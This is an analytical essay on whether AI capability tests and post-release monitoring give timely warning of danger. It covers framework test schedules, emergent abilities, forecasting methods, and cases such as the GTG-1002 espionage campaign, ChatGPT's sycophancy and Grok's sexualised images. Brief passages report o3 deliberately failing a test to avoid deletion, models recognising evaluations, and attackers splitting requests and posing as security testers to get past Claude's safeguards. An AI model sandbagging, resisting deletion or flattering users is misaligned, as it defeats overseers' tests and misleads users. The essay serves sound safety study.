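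The calculation so far assumes that ability rises smoothly, but developers produce new models in steps. If a developer trains a new model every six months, each step spans one and a half doublings, which is more than the buffer. If the steps fall at random points on the scale, the first model above the alert level will already be above the dangerous level about one time in three. Testing finished models more often would not help, because there is no model between the two to test. Testing a model during training might help, if the ability grows gradually as it trains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

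A late warning is still somewhat useful to the developer, which can hold the model back. It is less useful to people outside the company, because another developer may be close to releasing a similar model by the time they learn of the danger.

### Real schedules and moving thresholds

Real schedules vary, and many companies have promised none. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored 10% or less for how often they commit to test. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so with a buffer of one doubling, only the three-month rule would help much.

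Anthropic scored 100% because it had set limits in both time and computing power. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the rule as a full assessment after six months or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains in efficiency. Having both limits makes sense because a large training run can produce a large gain in capability within weeks, while better harnesses can improve the results people get from an unchanged model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again and now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Six months would exceed the invented developer's buffer, although Anthropic also publishes assessments of individual new models.

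Google comes closest to making this calculation explicit. The alert thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are meant to flag a critical level that a model may reach before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or adjust the alert, but it must first notice the faster progress. It decides whether a later version of a model needs a full assessment partly from the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and it may add quick versions of the dangerous-capability tests. A jump confined to one skill could go undetected by the general benchmarks, and Google would then depend on the quick tests or on reports from users. Testing at a fixed interval is therefore useful even when nothing seems to have changed.

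Google may also update the threshold after an alert has fired, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the original alert was too cautious, but if the judgement is wrong, the company loses part of its buffer.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because it concerns the speed of progress itself. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer reaches it if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. Anthropic compares the speed both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

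A company that waits to observe an acceleration in AI progress will be late. If the speed doubled overnight and the company needed six months of data to be confident, its models would by then have made as much progress as they used to make in a year. Chan and Huamani report, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, that in autumn 2026 METR examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Over the past year, the models had apparently gained as much on benchmarks as in the two years from October 2023. METR warned that the gain might be limited to well-specified tasks, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. But even if the finding is right, METR detected the acceleration only after it had happened.

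Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and together they suggest that a forecast can give warning before any test of a single model does. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a test score.

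Developers can also gain time by slowing down what comes after the test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days. For the invented developer, whose shortest warning time is one month, 14 days would be a modest addition, while 90 days would offset the whole interval between tests. The wait applies only to using a model to build its successors, so it gives no extra time against a danger the present model poses by itself.

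### What the model assumes

Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but could not calculate the sensitivity of any real set of tests from the results. The 8% and 41% figures are therefore useful for comparing testing strategies, but they do not estimate how often any institute misses a danger.

The single scale is the most obvious simplification. Bova and colleagues themselves think the greatest risks come from combinations of abilities, such as an agent that can plan over long periods, deceive people and collude with other systems. Each ability might stay below its own threshold while the combination is dangerous, and more tests of the separate abilities might not reveal this.

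The model also excludes false positives. Because the estimate is the highest success, a flawed test that wrongly registered level 8 would set the estimate at 8, and no later result could lower it. Without such errors, more tests are always better in the model, apart from their cost, but real testers also have to deal with false alarms. Bova and colleagues describe a related failure in which the detection lag is short but the warning changes nothing, because staff working to a tight deadline dismiss a true warning as a false positive.

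Finally, Bova and colleagues assume that new tests are independent of the old ones. If testers with a constant rate of 0.5 add a second, equally good set, the rate doubles to 1 and the chance of a miss falls from 8% to $\exp(-5)$, or 0.7%. But if both sets use the same inadequate harness, they will tend to fail on the same models, and the chance may stay close to 8%. A model that recognises tests could also weaken many results at once. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in trials by the UK AI Security Institute. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test but deliberately failed it because a hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted.

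## Sudden jumps in capability, and whether tests see them coming

A developer can schedule its tests around a known doubling time only while ability keeps rising at about that rate. If ability jumps, a model can pass both the alert level and the dangerous level between two consecutive tests. A steep line on a chart doesn't prove that ability has jumped, because four things can produce one.

A sudden jump may reflect an abrupt change in the ability itself, when a model acquires a new internal mechanism during training. The scoring may hide gradual progress until a model is good enough to earn its first points. Someone may find a better way to elicit what a model could already do. Or developers may have released no models between two distant points on a smooth curve, so that steady progress looks like a leap.

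The remedy for an apparent jump depends on its cause. If the scoring produced it, testers can give partial credit. If it reflects a gap between releases, the developer can test models during training. Jumps from better elicitation are harder to address because new methods can appear long after pre-release testing. Only an abrupt change in the ability itself strictly requires a forecast, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how often such changes happen.

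### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It measures size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of compute, but scores rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose in the same way at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. The paper lists more than 20 such abilities and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

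GPT-3 could not beat guessing on a test called Word in Context, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. More scale turned out to be enough. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but about eight times the training compute, later scored well above chance. Trying out an elicitation method on a small model can mislead in the same way. Prompting a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only above about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a tester who tried it on a smaller model would have had good reason to drop it.

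A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these leaps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has $L$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and it earns credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent,

$$\text{whole-task success} = p^L.$$

The table applies this to an invented ten-step task. Each row can stand for a new generation of model.

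| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Chance that 100 attempts produce no success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | About 0.001% |
| 90% | 34.9% | Practically none |
| 99% | 90.4% | Practically none |

Success on each step rises by about ten points per generation. A tester who scores only whole tasks, with 100 attempts per model, will probably record no successes for the first two generations, then something like 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. Scoring the steps instead gives an almost straight line, so the tester can work out the later results from the first two. Even when scoring only whole tasks, about 500 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success in the second generation.

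Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the leap became a smooth rise, and with more test questions they could detect that even the small models did better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent leaps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough rule.

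The evidence falls well short of supporting the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which appears in an account of this work published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which the jump had already happened, and the steps in an arithmetic problem are obvious. A tester who wants warning of a jump has to choose the right partial score beforehand, for a task that no model can yet do. The whole-task score is also often the one that matters for safety, since an intruder who gets nine steps out of ten right may gain nothing.

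Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models already assigned higher probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored two standard benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer, as the sceptics recommend, and still found sudden jumps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes predicting performance on particular tasks as an open problem, even with carefully chosen metrics.

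Some changes inside models seem to be abrupt. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models acquired abilities in sudden steps during training. Each ability appeared together with a new attention pattern, which determines which earlier parts of a text the model draws on. The timing depended on the random numbers used to initialise the model, and larger models tended to acquire the abilities earlier. When the researchers copied a learned pattern into a version of the model saved earlier in training, that version gained the ability too. A developer therefore can't rely on one training run to predict when the next will gain an ability, even if both use the same recipe.

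So both camps are right about some tasks, and for warning purposes it is probably safest to assume that either kind of leap can occur. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that people also use "emergent" for abilities that a model's developers did not specifically train it for. Such an ability could improve smoothly and still surprise everyone if nobody was measuring it.

### Methods for predicting a jump

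Developers can predict pretraining loss well. This measure of how badly a model guesses the next token falls smoothly as compute grows. It is harder to predict from the loss what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed the loss smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). Sudden rises were only one of five kinds of departure from this pattern among the other 28 tasks. Other scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

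The result also depended on how researchers ran the experiment. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one project but followed a clean trend in another, where details such as the number of answer choices were different. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing data, partly from models with at most a billion parameters, and expect that better methods may fix some of the problems. For now, a developer should check that a given task scales predictably before relying on an extrapolation.

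Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a method that requires no new training. They collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families and compressed each model's scores into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation. Write $S_m$ for these three numbers for model $m$, $C_m$ for its training compute, $f$ for its family and $Y_m$ for its success rate on some harder task. Their method assumes that

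$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(Y_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha,$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. In words, a family's general ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, although some families get more out of their compute than others. Success on the harder task then follows an S-curve in general ability. Because an S-curve starts almost flat and then steepens, researchers can fit it to weak models and read off where the steep part begins.

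Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones, including on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newly released models that September. The predictions remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model. This is better evidence than a fit to past data, because nobody could adjust the published formulas to fit the new results.

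The method adds little warning time for a model from a new family, because the forecast uses that model's own scores on simpler benchmarks and so cannot be made until someone has the model to test. It may still help testers decide where to look harder. Training on the test task can also distort the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which this practice made performance look more predictable while confounding comparisons over time.

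*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the benchmark scores of models that did not exist yet. The method uses a release date to predict the best model's rating, which is based on people comparing two models' answers side by side, and then uses that rating to predict a benchmark score. On past data, its typical error was about ten percentage points. In February 2025, the paper used this method to forecast scores for January 2026.

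Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best one on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 89% on single attempts in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 challenges, but the model would have scored about 78% even if it had failed the other five. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 in February 2026. The forecast correctly gave almost a year's notice of strong hacking ability, but it was at least 12 points too low, and underestimating is the more harmful error in a warning. Pimpale and colleagues had said the forecast might be too conservative because it did not account for models that use more computing time on each answer.

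Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, was 54% or 87%, depending on elicitation. The forecast is harder to judge because the benchmark turned out to be faulty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

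Snell and colleagues addressed the hardest case, in which every existing model is still guessing. They finetuned weak models, which means training them further on examples of one task, and found that the ability then appeared at a lower level of general ability than usual. More examples moved the point of appearance further. They modelled the score as

$$\text{score} = A \max\big(E(D) - \ell,\, 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C,$$

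where $\ell$ is the model's pretraining loss, $D$ the number of examples and $B$ the score from guessing. $E(D)$ is the loss at which the ability appears, and $A$, $k$, $a$ and $C$ are fitted constants. To predict when an ordinary model will manage the task, they shrink $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted the formula to small versions of the OpenLLaMA model and checked it against larger ones on four benchmarks. They could predict the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute on two benchmarks, and about half on the other two. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the method would give 8 to 19 months' notice, or less if training methods also improve.

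That would be ample time for a developer to prepare safeguards, but larger models had already passed all four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 family would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems. Their estimate was around 325 billion parameters, which they could not check because Meta had released no version above 70 billion. They doubt that finetuning on one task works as well for agents, which combine many skills. The method also needs examples of the task, so it cannot be used for a danger nobody has identified. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI made accurate predictions for tasks on which models had already begun to succeed, using models with a thousandth of the compute.

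### Whether precursors appear first

A short list of tests is safer if lesser abilities reliably appear before dangerous ones, one of the premises Barnett and Thiergart questioned. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint about very small models, tests this premise most directly.

Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. After the text "A B", a model with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Earlier researchers had shown that induction depends on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point, and raised an alarm in each when the previous-token head reached a fixed strength. The alarm came a median of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, before the model acquired induction.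 Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to 20 new models in two changed settings. In 19 of the 20 models, induction appeared within the predicted window of 300 steps.

Two weaker signals failed in this experiment. The models had slight success at copying before the leap, but this didn't help predict when the leap would come. An alarm based on training loss gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, in effect detecting the change as it happened. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) had expressed the hope that researchers could find levels of loss at which whole classes of dangerous ability tend to appear. Howe's result doesn't refute that, but it suggests that a signal closely tied to an ability can still come too late to be useful.

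A useful alarm must also not fire when no jump is coming, and Howe tested this with models that could not acquire induction. In the original setting, the alarm never fired for these models. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the previous-token head was useful for another purpose, and the alarm fired in all ten models that could not acquire induction. The false alarms stopped when Howe required both the internal precursor and the early copying behaviour for the alarm to fire.

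The same problem probably affects tests of whole skills. People and models learn to read code before they can break into computers, but also before they can do ordinary programming, so a test of code reading would flag almost every capable model. An evaluator needs a precursor, or a combination of precursors, that is specific to the danger.

Some evidence also comes from a larger model, OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In its published checkpoints, Howe found the previous-token head in place after a billion tokens of training, when the model still lacked induction. The model had induction by the next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens. But Howe limits the claim to named abilities whose internal precursors are already known. That excludes nearly everything on the developers' lists, because researchers can describe how a model continues a repeated sequence far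 better than how it plans a cyberattack.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found a trend break in April 2024, when growth in the best score went from about 8 points a year to about 15. The data ran to December 2025, 20 months after the break.

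Some of this delay is unavoidable, because six months after such a break the old and new trends are only about 3.5 points apart. Epoch AI's comparison page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists scores of 152, 153 and 157 for three leading models released within about three weeks of each other in late 2025. With that much variation between models, half a year of faster progress is easy to mistake for one good release.

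The new trend predicted scores well once Epoch had found it. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, close to GPT-6 Astra's score of 167. Epoch now lists a best score of 173, which would be several months ahead of the trend if it dated from the autumn. But the page is undated and Epoch's scores shift slightly between editions, so this is weak evidence of another break.

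Scores on individual benchmarks changed far less steadily over the same months. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. In this series, the only advance warning of Astra's result was Claude Opus 5's score six weeks earlier.

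The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day, using a harness with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The 37 points above 62.7% come from elicitation. Elicitation can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score. Scoring could still explain part of that rise, since small improvements at each step of a long game can add up to a sudden success, but nobody can tell how much without scores for the separate steps.

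The apparent leap on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, is even bigger, but the scores before and after it come from different versions of the set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

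On the corrected set, Epoch AI reports a score of 5% for Anthropic's leading model of November 2025 and 46% for the model OpenAI released 17 days later. Anyone who followed only Anthropic's models would have missed most of the progress. The climb from OpenAI's 46% to 97.6% took nine months, which is fast but not sudden. At the time, people had to track most of that climb on the faulty set.

Neither mathematics nor skill at unfamiliar games is on the developers' lists of dangers, so no framework required anyone to watch for these leaps or respond to them. The leaps did not show up in the general index either, because an average can stay steady even when some of its parts change abruptly. Astra's overall score was almost exactly on trend.

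METR's measurements are closer to a tested domain because they consist largely of software tasks, and so bear on the automation of AI research. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. On 29 January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was released a week after that estimate was published. Extending the 89-day trend to its release gives a horizon of just over nine hours, and the measured figure was about 12. The comparison is rough, because METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Even so, the trend gave reasonable warning of how large the next increase would be.

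Then METR ran out of hard enough tasks. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", and said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the terms of Bova and colleagues' model, test sensitivity is close to zero above that point, so a jump there would go unnoticed until METR had built longer tasks.

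Evaluators test cyberattack capability more thoroughly than any other, yet they still underestimated how fast it would improve. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute revised its estimate of how quickly models' cyber capability doubles. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the revised trend. Officials who followed the institute's work had good warning that models would soon be much better at hacking, but not of how much better these two would be. A forecast on Cybench also got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change. Because the institute was testing cyber capability, it could at least measure its error and adjust.

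The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert also substantially underestimates AI progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) states more generally that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures lag behind.

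A consistent bias is easier to correct than random error. A government that knows its advisers tend to predict advances later than they happen can plan for earlier dates, though it will sometimes prepare too soon. But it can measure the bias only from forecasting questions that have already been scored, and most of those concern existing benchmarks. Until an organisation builds a test for an ability, the government has no trend to extend and no expert forecast to correct.

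## Sudden changes in how AI is used

The way people use AI can change within days, even when no model has gained a new ability. Capability tests don't detect such a change because the models' scores stay the same.

### How use can change when ability does not

A capability test estimates how often an attempt at some harmful task succeeds. The amount of harm also depends on how many people try and how often. If $N$ people each make $a$ attempts a day and a share $q$ of the attempts succeeds, the number of successes per day is

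$$H = N a q.$$

With $q$ at 90%, 1,000 people who each try once a day produce 900 successes a day, and 100,000 people produce 90,000. The test result is the same in both cases.

A lower price raises $N$ and $a$, since a free tool attracts people who wouldn't pay for it. A new interface can do the same by removing steps. Someone who can type a request underneath a photograph doesn't have to save the picture, find a separate program and learn how it works. A product may also grow until a use that is rare among its users involves many people.

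Sometimes a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without an account that the developer could ban. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, which raises $q$ as well as $N$.

When one skilled user finds a prompt that works, or writes software around the model, others reuse it, which raises $q$ for people who would otherwise have failed. This is in effect elicitation after release, done by people outside the developer.

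### How people observe use after release

Anyone who monitors use after release, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended, has four main sources, and each leaves some people out.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | Chats on one company's service | Descriptions of common uses, with the size of each | Users of other services; people with rare uses |
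| Threat-intelligence reports | Accounts that a company's detectors or investigators find suspicious | Descriptions of particular attackers and their methods | Attackers who escape detection or use another company's model |
| Usage surveys | Answers from a sample of people or firms | Estimates of how many use AI, and for what | People who hide what they do, or whose use is not on the questionnaire |
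| Incident databases | News stories and reports from victims or witnesses | Dated records of harm | Victims who don't know of the harm, don't report it or don't connect it with AI |

Anthropic's system for the first kind of analysis, Clio, uses AI models to find patterns across millions of conversations without a human having to read them, much as Google Trends summarises web searches (*Clio*, 2024). One model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model checks each cluster's summary for private information. Clio also discards small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 chats, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's output.

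The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also delays detecting a new use. Suppose analysts look at a million conversations each week, and a new use starts with one conversation in that million and doubles weekly. It takes almost six weeks to reach 50 conversations. A larger sample would shorten the delay, but a new use of any size can still go unnoticed if users describe it in familiar words, because it then joins an existing cluster.

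Threat-intelligence reports can reveal even a single small group misusing AI, but the number of groups they list is a poor guide to how much misuse there is. Malpedia, an online index of research on malicious software, lists 37 numbered threat groups for Anthropic's September 2026 report and one for its November 2025 report. The increase may reflect more misuse, better detection or a different kind of report.

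Surveys have trouble detecting rare uses of AI. If 0.15% of the population uses AI in a particular way, a random sample of 2,000 people would include about three of them, and the survey would detect them only if they answered honestly.

None of these sources covers users of downloaded models well. Their conversations never reach the developer, so conversation analysis and threat reports based on the developer's own records miss them completely. A survey may include some of them. An incident database records only harm that becomes public, and the person who reports it may not know which model was involved. A fall in misuse on a company's own service is therefore ambiguous, because the people responsible may have given up or switched to a model that nobody monitors.

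### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

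A human operator chose each target. The group's software then divided the attack into small jobs for Claude, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

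Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate is based on the pace and volume of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other companies could compare with their own records, so outsiders must take the estimate largely on trust. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

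Anthropic was already testing its models' cyber capabilities, which it found had doubled in six months, and was also tracking real attacks. In June 2025 it had found an attacker who used its models during intrusions but still directed the work. The company therefore expected something of this kind, and was surprised mainly by how quickly it happened at scale. The group mostly used ordinary open-source security testing tools, and its own contribution was the software that connected them to Claude. Better models may also have contributed, so this may not have been purely a change in use.

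Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can work out how long it went undetected. The company says only that it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the first sign. It also improved its cyber classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests, and began prototyping an early detection system for autonomous attacks.

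Clio would probably have been little help, because a group with only a few accounts could fall below its minimum number of users, and it would have grouped jobs that looked like security testing with real security testing.

### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

A harmful pattern of use can also develop among people who mean no harm. In 2025 OpenAI had to deal with users who had become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and with the model's tendency to flatter and agree with people (sycophancy). In April it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

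OpenAI had long tested how its models respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm, and in April it was also studying how its models affected users' emotional well-being. But it did not announce until 27 October, about six months after the withdrawn update, that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

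On the same day the company published its first estimates of how common the problems were.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A rate of 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

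OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. Measuring something so rare is hard because false positives can outnumber true ones. If a share $p$ of users has the problem, and a detector catches a share $s$ of them but also wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, then

$$\text{share of users flagged} = s\,p + f(1-p).$$

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users. If 0.15% of users have the problem, the detector flags about 1.13% of users, and only about one in eight of those flagged has the problem. If the share of users with the problem doubles to 0.3%, the flagged share rises to 1.27%. Someone who watched only the flags would see a 12% increase and could easily miss that the problem had doubled.

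The published estimates also can't show whether anything changed suddenly, because there are no comparable figures from earlier months. Dependence may have surged, grown slowly or stayed equally common while the number of users increased. OpenAI says future measurements may not be directly comparable with these.

The evidence is better on whether a test could have exposed the model's part in the problem. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations that indicated emotional reliance. The August version responded as the company wanted in 50% of them, and the updated version did so in 97%. The 50% result suggests that the same test would have revealed the weakness before release if it had existed in August, although it doesn't describe ordinary chats. The 97% is less informative, because OpenAI used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the model and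 to grade it. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

Long conversations were a separate weakness. OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but that safeguards in long conversations still needed improvement. It later reported new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In the same update, it said that a court had combined several mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

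OpenAI has also worked on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages. This work currently covers self-harm and harm to others, but the company may try similar methods for biology and cyber safety. Such methods might have been useful against GTG-1002, whose individual requests revealed little about its purpose.

### Grok and sexualised images of real people

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has a public account on his social network, X. Anyone can address it in a reply, and everyone can see its answer. xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content since August 2025, according to TechSpot. Newswav reported that on 29 December X users got a feature for altering real photographs. It was free, with daily limits. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

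Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, in their New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The number rose fourteenfold with no change in price. The new feature came only two days before the surge, so the count doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the feature and how much to Musk's post and the imitation that followed.

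Much of the rise came from users making images that undressed or sexualised people. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%, or about three million, from a random sample of 20,000 images, but it also counted men and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the classification of images adds further uncertainty. SpaceDaily pointed out that the group did not say how many of the people pictured had consented.

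Outsiders noticed almost at once. On 31 December Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the images it was observing, according to Indicator. On 2 January Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from the preceding days for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. The report also shows that the interface mattered. Users could find a picture and have it altered without leaving the conversation, and 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post.

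X first limited the feature on 8 January by restricting image generation on the network to paying users. At the average rate of those nine days, each day of delay added about 200,000 sexualised images of women. The number of images fell significantly after the restriction, which suggests that price had mattered too. On 14 January X announced wider restrictions on undressing real people, but The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images the next day.

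The counts were possible because Grok posted its images publicly. They leave out images people made privately in Grok's own app, which was still free after the first restriction, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Even when posts are public, researchers may not be able to study them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the network.

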